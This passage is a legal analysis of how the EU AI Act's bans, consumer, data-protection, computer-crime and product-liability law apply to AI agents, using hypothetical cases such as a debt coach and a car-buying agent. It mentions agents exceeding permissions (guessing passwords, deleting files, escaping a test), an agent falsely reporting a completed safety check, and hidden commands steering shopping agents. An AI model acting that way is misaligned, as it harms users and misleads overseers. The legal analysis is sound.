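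Safeguards do not make a manipulative agent lawful. Article 5 contains no exemption for companies that did their best to prevent manipulation, and the allowance for incidental manipulation comes from the guidelines. A firm would struggle to rely on that allowance if its monitoring revealed the false deadlines and it let them continue, because it could no longer call them incidental or unforeseeable. Failing to monitor the agent would not protect the firm either, because the Commission considers what the firm could reasonably have foreseen as well as what it knew.

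## Harm that does not pass through a manipulated person

Suppose the debt coach had access to Marta's bank account and, instead of talking her into a loan, transferred €6,626 to the firm. Marta would lose the same amount as before, but neither ban would apply, because the loss would not result from a distortion of her behaviour.

An agent with tools can cause this kind of harm during ordinary tasks. A photographer asks an agent to free up space on a server, and it deletes ten years of clients' pictures. A traveller wants flights in May, and an agent buys non-refundable tickets for March for €2,300. A company's agent needs a file from a supplier's password-protected system and guesses the password. The damage may be serious in all three cases, but nobody has been deceived or pressured.

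The manipulation ban can apply again once a person is involved. If the company's agent phones the supplier's help desk, poses as an employee and gets the password reset, it has used a deceptive technique on the help desk worker. Article 5(1)(a) also covers harm to other people, so it could protect customers whose data then leaks. The ban may therefore cover the theft of a file only if the agent had to talk to someone to get it.

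### Why sexual deepfakes needed their own ban

In its May 2026 review of the bans, the European Commission considered whether Article 5(1)(a) or (b) could cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It concluded that neither could, because such systems "do not manipulate children and victims to engage them in harmful behaviour".

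A woman whose face appears in such an image has not made a decision. A lawyer could try to rely on the viewers' decisions instead. For example, an employer who dismisses a teacher over a fake picture has been misled into a decision that harms someone else. The Commission does not discuss this argument, and it would help few victims, because these images humiliate people even when every viewer knows they are fake.

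The same reasoning excludes the photographer, the traveller and the supplier, because an AI system harmed them without manipulating them.

Lawmakers decided that other laws did not do enough about the deepfakes. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), AlgorithmWatch supported a new ban, arguing that existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly address how platforms spread the images rather than how people make them. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position* that governments added the ban to their draft position at the last minute in March 2026, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia had threatened to block the amendment.

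The final text, as published on EUR-Lex, adds two points to Article 5(1). Both prohibit placing certain AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them:

- **Point (ba)** covers a system that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or showing that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".
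- **Point (bb)** covers a system that "generates or manipulates material or performance" within the definitions in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. It makes an exception where a "without right" defence applies under national law, for instance for police investigations.

A provider can breach these bans even if it did not intend its system to produce such material, but a deployer breaches them only by using a system for that purpose. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation that the ban on use does not cover accidental generation. If a marketing agent produces a nude image of a real person while designing an advertisement, the company running it is therefore not in breach, but the agent's provider may be.

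Neither point mentions manipulation, distorted behaviour or significant harm, which shows that Article 5 can prohibit a direct harm when lawmakers are able to describe it. Harmful actions by agents are harder to describe, because deleting files, spending money and logging in to computers are normal tasks that become wrongful only when the agent has no permission. Point (ba) solves a similar problem by making consent decisive, so lawmakers could draft a ban on unauthorised actions. But permission to use a computer is often vague or implied, so a company would find it much harder to know in advance whether its agent would comply.

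### The suggestion to ban AI made for malware

One Member State, unnamed in the review, proposed considering a ban that comes closer to what agents do. It would have covered AI made to write or spread malicious software capable of damaging critical infrastructure, breaching databases or endangering people's fundamental rights. The European Commission replied that EU law seemed to cover these risks sufficiently, but marked the subject for further monitoring.

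The Commission's examples were EU cybersecurity legislation, including the Cyber Solidarity Act, and Directive 2013/40/EU on attacks against information systems. The Cyber Solidarity Act helps governments detect and respond to large attacks, but does not ban building malware. The directive is more relevant because it requires Member States to punish unauthorised access to computers, interference with systems and data, and the intentional supply of programs designed mainly for such offences.

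That is a reasonable answer for an AI system that somebody built to write malware, since the builder has the necessary intent. It does not cover a general-purpose agent that breaks into a computer because this was the quickest way to finish its task. The proposed ban would not have covered such an agent either, because the ban was limited to systems "intended" for malware.

### A seller's agent misleads a buyer's agent

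The hardest cases are those in which the deceived party is software. Suppose Elena tells her shopping agent to buy a used electric car for no more than €15,000, with a battery that still holds at least 85% of its original capacity. The agent may pay without asking her again.

A dealer's sales agent offers a car for €14,500 and states that the battery holds 91%. The figure in the dealer's records is 68%. The sales agent also falsely claims that another buyer will take the car at six o'clock. Elena's agent has found a similar car with a sound battery for €14,700, but it drops that offer and buys the dealer's car while Elena is at work. The car is worth about €9,800 with its worn battery, so she has overpaid by about €4,700.

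Most conditions of the manipulation ban are easy to meet here. The dealer uses an AI system, the battery figure is a deceptive technique, and €4,700 is a significant loss for many households. But the ban protects people's decisions, and Elena's agent is not a person, so an authority would have to show that the sales agent distorted Elena's own behaviour.

There is a good case that it did. The purchase is legally hers, since software cannot own a car or owe €14,500, and Article 5(1)(a) does not say that a deceptive message must reach its victim directly. If Elena had sent her brother to the dealer, the ban could clearly apply, because he would be the person deceived and she would be the other person who suffers the harm. It would be odd if she lost that protection by sending software instead, and it would give dealers a reason to deceive customers' agents rather than the customers themselves.

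However, Elena made her only decision, to delegate the purchase within sensible limits, before the dealer's agent said anything, and nothing impaired her ability to make it. The Commission's reasoning on deepfakes also supports the dealer, because it focuses on whether the system manipulates a victim into harmful behaviour. The dealer can also argue that Article 5 should be interpreted narrowly, and that giving a false battery figure for a used car is an ordinary lie that other laws already prohibit.

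An authority might avoid the dispute by looking for a later decision by Elena herself. People who buy from a trader online can usually withdraw within 14 days. If Elena's agent reports that the battery holds 91%, and she keeps the car for that reason, the false figure has misled her and the ban should apply. The same is true if the agent shows her the offer first and she approves it. If she never looks at the offer or the report, the dealer has the better argument on the present wording.

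The case is weaker still when a trick works only on machines. Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, gives two examples in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, whose series on the subject had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. One is a change to product pictures that people cannot see but that alters how an agent classifies the product. The other is a malicious command hidden in content that an agent reads. A hidden command to accept any price would not have impaired Elena's judgement if she had been shopping herself. The exploitation ban does not help, because a weakness in her software is not a vulnerability due to her age, disability or social or economic situation.

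### How easily shopping agents are steered

Busch expects agents to resist some of the pressure that works on people, such as countdown timers, low-stock warnings and buttons that shame the customer for declining. He calls this benefit plausible but unproven. If he is right, the invented rival buyer had little effect on Elena's agent, and the false battery figure caused the harm.

Experiments partly support him. *SusBench* (2025) inserted nine common kinds of dark pattern into real consumer websites and gave computer-using agents more than 300 tasks there. Like the human participants, the agents were especially susceptible to preselected options, tricky wording and hidden information, and resisted more obvious pressure better. An agent is thus no safeguard against a seller who hides an extra charge, though newer agents may do better.

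Agents can also lose their users' money without any deception. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models bargained with one another as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models obtained much better deals than others, and buyers' agents sometimes overspent or accepted unreasonable offers. If Elena's agent had simply bargained badly, the dealer would not have breached the ban, and her complaint would be against the company that supplied her agent.

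This creates a problem of proof, because the dealer can claim that her agent would have overpaid anyway. But that claim is easier to check than a similar claim about a person, since nobody can repeat Marta's five weeks with the debt coach. An authority that has the same version of the agent and a record of the offers could run the purchase a hundred times with the true battery figure and a hundred times with the false one. If the agent chose the dealer's car in 4 runs with the true figure and in 90 with the false one, the effect of the lie would be clear.

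Sellers are also likely to learn what works on agents, so results from today's shops may not hold for long. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) simulates a market in which sellers adapt to buyers' assistants.

### Consumer law

The dealer's most immediate problem is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It prohibits false information likely to make a consumer take a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy and on what terms, that they would not otherwise have taken. It does not require significant harm, so it would also apply if Elena's agent had overpaid by €40 for headphones.

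The directive raises the same question about whose decision counts, but the argument for Elena is stronger here. The directive aims to protect consumers' economic interests, and the dealer's false claim led directly to a contract in her name. The rule on aggressive practices fits her case less well. As *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) explains, a practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to. Pressure on Elena's agent may not affect her freedom at all, and nobody has established how an average shopping agent behaves.

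| Elena's purchase | Manipulation ban | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Her agent shows her the false figure and she approves | Applies if the loss is significant for her | Applies |
| Her agent buys alone and she never checks | Doubtful | Probably applies |
| A hidden command makes her agent accept any price | Probably does not apply | Uncertain |
| Her agent buys alone and overpays by €40 because of a lie | Does not apply: harm too small | Probably applies |

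Busch has more doubts about the directive than this table reflects. He questions whether rules written to protect people from having their biases exploited still serve their purpose when agents do the buying. He counts the lack of any protection for agents against manipulation among the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law. Others include the validity of contracts that agents conclude, and whether an agent can "explicitly acknowledge" a duty to pay, as EU law requires of consumers who order online.

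The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics, has drafted a model rule that would close the gap, though it has no legal force. The rule would forbid businesses from running online interfaces in ways likely to distort or impair a digital assistant's ability to perform its functions. This wording covers hidden commands and altered pictures, and courts would not have to decide whether software can make a free choice.

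Elena's own agent may also favour certain dealers' cars because its provider earns a commission from them. Busch thinks that existing duties to disclose how a service ranks products probably extend to an agent's recommendations. But if the agent buys without making a recommendation, the disclosure may come too late to affect anyone's decision. He therefore suggests "loyalty by design" duties for agent providers, combined with transparency about their commercial relationships.

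In the case of the traveller with flights in the wrong month, no trader misled anyone. EU law gives consumers remedies, such as a price reduction, against a supplier of faulty digital services, but leaves damages to national law. A refund of a €20 subscription would cover little of the €2,300. Busch finds little specific guidance in EU consumer law on how to divide such losses among the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader. It is also unsettled whether the rules on unauthorised payments protect someone whose agent exceeds its instructions.

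### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. The dealer that sells cars on its own website is not a platform, so the article does not apply to it. The article also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out.

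If Elena's agent had found the car on a large online marketplace, Article 25 would apply to the marketplace's interface, not to the sales agent's lie. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the design of their services, including their algorithms. This duty might lead a marketplace to look for hidden commands in its listings, but it would not get Elena her money back.

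Many agents also never use an ordinary interface. They exchange data directly with a shop's software, so rules about buttons and layouts have nothing to regulate. Busch proposes building consumer protection into the technical protocols that agents use to trade, once it is clearer which protocols will prevail.

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the photographer's clients better. A company that stores personal data must protect it against accidental loss, and people who suffer damage from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation. These rules apply even though an agent deleted the pictures and manipulated nobody. But pictures of landscapes are not personal data, and the regulation does not apply to someone who lets an agent tidy up a private family archive.

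Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would help a customer whose contract an insurer's agent cancels without human review. There are exceptions, including for decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. The right also fits Elena's case poorly, because she wanted her agent to decide for her.

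Data protection law can also apply to the seller's side. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether agents act illegally under EU law, includes an agent that sets personalised prices. It could use its tools to track customers' locations unlawfully, which may breach Article 22 and several other GDPR provisions. The customer might pay more without being lied to or pressured, so the manipulation ban would probably not cover this harm.

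### Criminal law on attacks against computers

Directive 2013/40/EU clearly covers a criminal who sends an agent to break into a company's network, because the agent is then a tool like any other program. The directive also covers the deliberate deletion of someone else's data.

But the offences require intent, and the directive's recitals exclude criminal liability without it. The company in the earlier example asked its agent to fetch a file and did not know that the agent would guess a password. The directive can also make a company liable for poor supervision, but only if the poor supervision allowed "a person" under the company's authority to commit an offence for its benefit. An agent is not a person under the directive, just as it is not one under the manipulation ban. National courts may find intent if the company knew that its agent tended to guess passwords and accepted the risk,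 but that depends on each country's criminal law.

This is the clearest of the gaps considered here. Under the Commission's interpretation, the manipulation ban can apply to conduct that no human intended, but only if a person was manipulated. Computer-crime law requires human intent. An agent that breaks into a computer on its own initiative, as in the laboratory incidents of 2026, may therefore fall outside both. The victim can still sue for damages under national law, and the GDPR applies if personal data leaks. The Commission's reply to the malware proposal did not address this case.

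### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every Member State. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive interfaces from online platforms to all traders, including Elena's dealer. The Commission could itself investigate certain infringements that affect much of the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

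Article 10 prohibits interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate "consumers" or distort their economic behaviour. On that wording alone, a dealer could still argue that it had deceived only an agent, not a consumer. But the Commission could add to a list of prohibited designs without a new law, and might use this power against tricks aimed at agents.

The proposal also tackles problems with AI agents that act on people's behalf, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), an article by a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) says it remains to be seen whether the proposal can deliver a high level of protection on AI agents.

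Busch had urged the Commission in July to use this law to settle the basic questions about agents. He thinks acting too late is now riskier than acting too early, because companies are already building the infrastructure for agents to trade. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal, which would apply only 12 months after it enters into force. Even if they adopted it during 2027, Elena would have to rely on the existing directive until 2028.

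## Which company answers when several build and run an agent

The debt coach and the dealer's sales agent were each built and run by a single company, so it was clear whom an authority should pursue. Often several companies build and run an agent, and when it harms someone, each can blame another.

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and rents it to a software firm. The firm builds the debt coach and sells it to loan brokers. The coach looks up a customer's debts by calling a credit-data company's online service. A broker offers the coach to the public, and Marta asks it for help.

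| Party | Role under the Act | Does Article 5 bind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Not for the model alone |
| Software firm | Provider of the AI system | Yes, for selling the coach |
| Credit-data company | Neither, if its service is ordinary software | No |
| Loan broker | Deployer | Yes, for using the coach |
| Marta | Neither | No |

Because the bans cover systems and not models, they bind the laboratory only if it also sells its own chatbot or agent. The credit-data company would be the provider of its service if that service were itself an AI system, such as one that predicts when a debtor is most anxious.

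The broker is the deployer because it has authority over the coach. Authority here means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used, according to paragraph 17 of the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices. Under paragraph 18, the broker remains the deployer if it hires a contractor to run the coach, and the employees who write the coach's instructions do not become deployers.

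Article 5 doesn't mention providers or deployers. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* argues that it therefore binds anyone who places a prohibited system on the market. The Act supports this by defining an importer as someone in the EU who places a foreign company's system on the market. A German reseller that brings in an American debt coach would thus commit one of the acts that Article 5 prohibits. Even on this reading, the bans don't cover the credit-data company, because it neither sells nor uses the coach.

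### What each party knew and could have prevented

Article 5 separately prohibits placing a banned system on the market, putting it into service and using it. If the coach falsely tells Marta that its offer ends at midnight, the software firm may have broken the manipulation ban by selling the coach, and the broker by using it. An authority does not have to choose between them, but in paragraph 20 the European Commission wants it to consider which party was best placed to prevent the problem. That depends on where the false deadline came from.

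If the broker wrote the invented deadline into the coach's instructions, the broker is plainly in breach. The software firm has a good defence if it built in a check on invented deadlines and the broker switched it off, because the Commission expects deployers not to bypass a provider's safeguards. If the firm built in no check, it is in a weaker position, since it could easily foresee that some broker would try this.

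The coach may instead have invented the deadline because the software firm had trained it to maximise signed loans. The firm chose that objective and could have tested its effects. The broker used a manipulative system, and Article 5 does not require it to have known that the system was manipulative. But under paragraph 94 of the guidelines, an authority would ask whether the broker could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A broker that had tested the coach and read samples of its messages might escape blame for the first week, but would be unlikely to after ten customers had complained about the same deadline.

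If the habit comes from the laboratory's model, the software firm is still responsible for it as part of the system it sells. The firm is in a similar position if another company has adapted the model, for instance by training it further on recordings of successful sales calls. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats such "fine-tuners" as a distinct group alongside model providers, integrators and deployers, but the Act has no separate role for them. A fine-tuner may become the provider of the adapted model, but that alone does not make it subject to Article 5, even though its training gave the model the habit.

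Finally, the credit-data company may send wrong information. If its records show a wage seizure that no creditor has requested, the coach will pass on a false warning, even though nobody designed a deceptive technique and the coach did not learn one. The ban probably does not cover such an accident. The case for applying it would be stronger if the software firm knew that the data were unreliable and kept using them because frightened customers sign sooner.

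The software firm's responsibility may be harder to establish if the coach starts manipulating people only after the sale. Suppose it learned to invent deadlines from its interactions with the broker's customers. The firm's prohibited act would be the sale, which took place before the coach had manipulated anyone. The Commission would ask whether the later behaviour was reasonably likely from the start. It also calls for continuous monitoring and updates, but the firm could contest that demand because Article 5 does not expressly require it to keep checking a system after selling it.

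### Terms that forbid manipulation

The software firm's contract will probably forbid brokers from using the coach to manipulate people. Paragraph 40 of the European Commission's guidelines says providers should exclude prohibited practices in their terms of use and tell deployers what human oversight the system needs.

Under paragraph 14, the bans bind deployers whatever the provider's terms say. A broker that ignores the clause therefore breaks the ban as well as the contract, and one whose contract has no such clause would still break the ban by doing the same thing.

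The clause alone does not protect the software firm either, because the Commission also expects working safeguards. In paragraph 41, the Commission accepts that some providers can do little beyond giving instructions and restricting use. A company that sells emotion recognition software, for example, may not know whether a customer will use it in a workplace, where the Act bans it with few exceptions. But the Commission makes this allowance mainly for bans that depend on a very specific purpose, and a footnote lists those in Article 5(1)(d) to (h), which do not include the bans on manipulation and exploitation. The maker of a debt coach can test how the coach talks to hesitant customers without knowing which broker will buy it.

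Under paragraph 41, a provider should also act once it learns that a particular customer is misusing its system. It may learn this from a complaint, or from its own checks if the system runs on a platform it controls. Many agents run on their provider's servers, so a provider that checks its agent's conversations may find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the misuse.

### Agents that people build at home

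Article 2(10), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts private individuals from the Act's deployer obligations when they use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity". The provider's duties still protect someone who uses a ready-made assistant, but a user who has assembled the agent loses that safeguard.

Imagine that Jonas connects a freely available model to his email account and asks it to find €9,000 for a trip. The agent writes to his 81-year-old aunt that he will lose his flat unless she sends the money that day, and she empties her savings account.

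If Jonas told the agent to lie, he has probably committed fraud. The European Commission does not regard criminal activity as purely personal, even when nobody profits from it (paragraph 34), so Jonas would count as a deployer and would have breached Article 5. If he never read the messages and had no idea what the agent would write, he probably lacked the intent that fraud requires. He would then keep the exemption for personal use, and no company would have supplied the finished agent. His aunt could demand her money back under civil law, but it is doubtful that anyone would have broken the bans.

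An authority could try to treat Jonas as a provider instead, because Article 2(10) exempts only deployers, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. But a provider must also put the system into service under its own name or trademark, and a program on a home laptop hardly fits that description. The Commission's example of in-house development is a public authority that builds a system to predict benefit fraud.

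The exemption does not cover freelancers or anyone who regularly earns money from the activity. If Jonas used the same agent every week to sell second-hand phones, he would be acting professionally.

A business that builds its own agent gets no exemption. Under paragraph 19 of the guidelines, a company that develops a system and then uses it is both provider and deployer, and has to meet the obligations of each. This answers part of the criticism by Osmond and Jego, who think the division between the two roles collapses in such cases.

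### Free and open-source agents

Developers release many agents under free and open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and share the software. Article 2(12) exempts these systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. A developer whose open-source agent manipulates people therefore cannot rely on the exemption.

Some developers are also outside the bans because they don't supply their agents commercially. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A student who posts an agent online as a hobby is probably not placing it on the market, but a company that gives one away to attract customers for its paid hosting service probably is. Anyone who then runs either agent in a business becomes a deployer and must comply with the bans.

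After an open release, a developer also cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, and it may never learn what they do with them. Its main chance to prevent manipulation is before release, though users can later remove the safeguards. A court that applied the Commission's test of feasible and proportionate measures would have to expect less monitoring from this developer than from one that runs the agent on its own servers, but it could still expect testing before release.

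### Agents that call or create other agents

An agent may consist of several agents. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a financial adviser that combines separate agents for analysing data, analysing trades, executing trades and evaluating risk. A company that sells them together is the provider of the whole product and cannot blame one of the component agents.

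Agents that are harmless individually can still fall under the ban when they are combined, because paragraph 74 of the guidelines covers techniques that have a compound effect. For example, one agent could pick out customers in arrears, another could write urgent messages, and a third could choose the hour when each customer is most anxious. Building a system into a larger one also counts as use, so a broker that connects agents from three suppliers would answer for the combination, even if each agent had passed every test on its own.

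The roles are less clear when an agent finds its own helpers. Suppose the debt coach hires a "persuasion agent" it finds online. The persuasion agent's provider must comply with the bans if it offers the agent in the EU. Whether the broker is also a deployer of that agent depends on what "authority" means. The broker did not choose the helper and may not know it exists, but it decided to let the coach hire others and it benefits from the loans. The better view is that the broker answers for helpers its agent engages on its behalf, because companies could otherwise avoid the ban by letting their software choose suppliers.

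The same reasoning applies if the coach creates a new agent to write follow-up messages. Under the Act, only people, companies, public authorities and other bodies can be providers or deployers, not software. The new agent is part of the service the broker offers, so the broker is at least its deployer. The software firm's position depends on whether it designed the coach to create agents and could foresee what they would do. The Commission's guidelines do not cover such cases.

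### The problem of many hands

The examples so far assume that an authority can trace the false deadline to its source. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will usually be possible. They describe a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are so scattered that no company sees the whole risk.

In their account, the Act relies on companies further down the chain to manage risks with the help of assurances from those above them. A model's developer cannot foresee everything that will happen once another company adds tools and uses it in a new setting. The company that runs the agent knows the setting but may not understand the model or have the technical means to monitor or override the agent. When agents from different companies interact, no single company can collect all the information needed to manage the risk.

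The main reply is that the Act already obliges companies to share information:

- **Article 25(2)** applies when someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.
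- **Article 25(4)** requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with suppliers of models, tools and services about the information and help it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not.
- **Article 53** requires providers of general-purpose AI models to tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. Some open-source models are exempt.

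The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page has the current text of the first two duties. The Digital Omnibus added the list of what original providers must share, and Article 25(4) now explicitly mentions AI models. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported a provisional agreement to extend cooperation duties to model providers and make breaches punishable.

This reply works much better for a recruitment agent than for the debt coach, because both duties in Article 25 concern high-risk systems. A coach that assesses whether customers are creditworthy would be high-risk, but one that only advises them and arranges loans probably would not. If the coach is not high-risk, the software firm could rely on Article 53 for information about the model, but not on Article 25 for information about the credit-data service. Article 25 also does not oblige the broker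 to pass customers' complaints to the software firm, although those complaints may be the best early sign of manipulation.

Even for high-risk agents, Schnurr thinks written agreements are particularly hard to get from services that an agent contacts while running. The operator of a search engine may not know that a high-risk system is using it. The operator also usually cannot rely on the open-source exemption, because free services are rarely open-source.

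Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Companies would pass information along the chain from one contract to the next. This would be easier to operate, but nobody would have to provide information about a service the agent had found for itself. Schnurr's paper is in the same industry-supported CERRE series as Busch's. Microsoft, one of the series' supporters, supplies AI models and services that the duty could cover.

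For the bans, the many-hands argument is stronger on prevention and proof than on legal responsibility. Under Article 5, another company's failure to share information does not excuse the software firm or the broker, and both can be in breach. But the Commission asks what each company could reasonably have foreseen. The firm can say that it never saw the broker's conversations, and the broker can say that it never saw the training. If an authority accepts both answers, nobody is responsible for the false deadline. The authority should therefore also ask what each company could have found out by testing the coach or requesting information.

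### Who pays for the damage

The Act doesn't let individuals sue under it, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, so Marta would have to sue under other laws to get her money back. The bans leave those laws intact, according to paragraph 49 of the guidelines.

The most important new law is the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that does not mention software. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether customers download it or use it online, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

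An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

Under the directive, a company that makes a defective component can also be liable, alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. Components include software and some connected digital services. The laboratory and the credit-data company, which the bans do not bind, could therefore have to pay if a defect in the model or the data service made the coach defective. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide it among themselves. A broker that only uses the coach is usually not liable under this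 directive.

Manufacturers used to have a strong defence if a defect arose after the product had left their control. Under the new directive, a manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by software or updates while the product is still within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A firm that hosts and updates its agent therefore cannot defend itself by showing that such a defect arose after the sale. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

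A manufacturer can still argue that it never put the product on the market, for example because someone stole it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that AI makes this defence harder to judge. It is unclear whether a manufacturer can simply say that the product left its control against its will, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent that. The software firm could not use this defence for the debt coach, because it chose to sell the coach.

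More basically, the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so Marta could not use it to recover hers. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally. A user who self-harms because of a companion app could claim, as could a family whose agent deletes their photographs. Marta would do better to claim against the broker, under national contract law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which entitles consumers to remedies such as compensation.

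### California's rule against blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, limits the defences available in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. Defendants who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

In a Californian version of Marta's case, the rule would apply to the laboratory, the fine-tuner, the software firm and the broker. It is not limited to particular kinds of damage, so it would help with a financial loss that the EU directive leaves out. But it only removes a defence, so Marta would still have to prove a ground for her claim, such as negligence or fraud. Under the EU directive, she would not have to prove fault if the coach had injured her.

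The Californian law also lets defendants dispute what caused the harm, argue that they could not have foreseen it, and blame another company. The software firm could not argue in court that the coach had invented the deadline by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the coach to do so. When an agent chooses its own methods, those two arguments may rest on much the same evidence, and a court would have to decide where the prohibited argument ends and the permitted one begins.

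## Whether the Act reaches agents still in testing or internal use

The companies behind the debt coach had already sold it or offered it to the public. In the best-known agent incidents of 2026, agents broke into other organisations' systems while AI laboratories were still testing them. Whether the Act applies during testing depends on what counts as releasing an AI system or model, and on how far the exclusions for research and testing extend.

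### When the Act starts to apply

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU. Putting into service includes a provider's own use, so a company can bring an agent under the Act without selling it. For general-purpose AI models, the article mentions only placing on the market.

Two exclusions protect research:

- **Article 2(6)** excludes systems and models that someone develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
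- **Article 2(8)** excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions.

Article 2(6) fits a university that builds and uses an agent only to plan chemistry experiments. A company that trains a model to sell access to it also has a commercial purpose, so it will usually have to rely on Article 2(8). Other EU laws, including data protection law, still apply under that exclusion.

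Article 3(57) defines testing in real-world conditions as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act.

### The bans before release

Suppose the software firm's engineers test the unfinished debt coach on simulated customers, and it invents a deadline in every second conversation. The firm has not breached Article 5, because this is testing before release. Under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, developers may experiment at this stage with techniques that would be manipulative in a consumer product. They need to, because they cannot remove a tactic from an agent without first getting the agent to use it.

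The firm then invites 200 people with missed payments to use the coach for a month, and arranges real loans for those who accept. This is a test in real-world conditions, so Article 2(8) does not exclude it. The firm could object that Article 5 prohibits only placing on the market, putting into service and use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2025), quotes a passage of the guidelines in which the Commission describes "use" as happening after a system is placed on the market or put into service.

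The objection probably fails, because a firm that arranges real loans through its coach has put the coach into service for its own use. A real-world trial counts as putting a system into service unless it follows the supervised procedures in Articles 57 and 60, and Article 60 expressly states that the bans still apply. More companies may face this question, since the European Commission says the Digital Omnibus aimed to open real-world testing to more of them.

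It is less clear whether the Act exempts experiments on manipulation with human participants. The Google DeepMind studies described earlier used a commercial model, not one built specifically for research, so Article 2(6) might not cover a similar experiment in the EU. Even if the Act applied, the experiment would not breach the bans if participants could lose only a few euros.

An agent that escapes from a test is the hardest case. For example, a configuration error could connect the unfinished coach to a real messaging service. The coach then sends deceptive messages to strangers in Portugal, and one of them loses €5,000 as a result. The firm did not supply the coach to anyone or plan a test outside the laboratory. An authority could argue that the test still took place in real-world conditions, even if the firm did not intend it to. However, the definition in Article 3(57) describes a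 deliberate test, so the firm has the better argument on the wording, even though the victim needs protection as much as Marta does.

### Agents that a company keeps for itself

AI companies often use their models for months before the public can. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Companies might use these unreleased models for legal or personnel work, or to help develop the next model.

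Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their most capable models.

For AI systems, the argument that the Act applies to internal use is fairly strong, because the definition of putting into service mentions the provider's own use. Pistillo reasons that a developer from any country puts an agent into service when it gives staff in an EU office access to the agent. The Act may also apply if a laboratory runs the agent outside the EU and its European staff use the results. In Pistillo's view, internal use falls outside the Act only if the system is solely for scientific research, though testing before internal use begins is arguably outside it too.

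On this reading, the bans protect employees. Suppose a laboratory uses its own agent in its Dublin office to answer questions about pay, and the agent gives an employee in debt false information that leads her to give up a €6,000 bonus. The manipulation ban could apply just as if the laboratory had bought the agent from someone else. It could also cover a coding agent that falsely tells an engineer that it has completed a safety check, if the engineer then approves a release that seriously harms other people. If the laboratory used these agents only in California, and nobody in the EU used their output, the Act would not apply.

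A laboratory that uses an agent to help build its next model would find it hard to argue that the agent serves only scientific research if staff also used it for other work, or if the next model was a commercial product.

### Models in training

The wording on models is less favourable to regulators. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties for models should apply "once" the models are placed on the market. On these provisions alone, a model in training is outside the Act.

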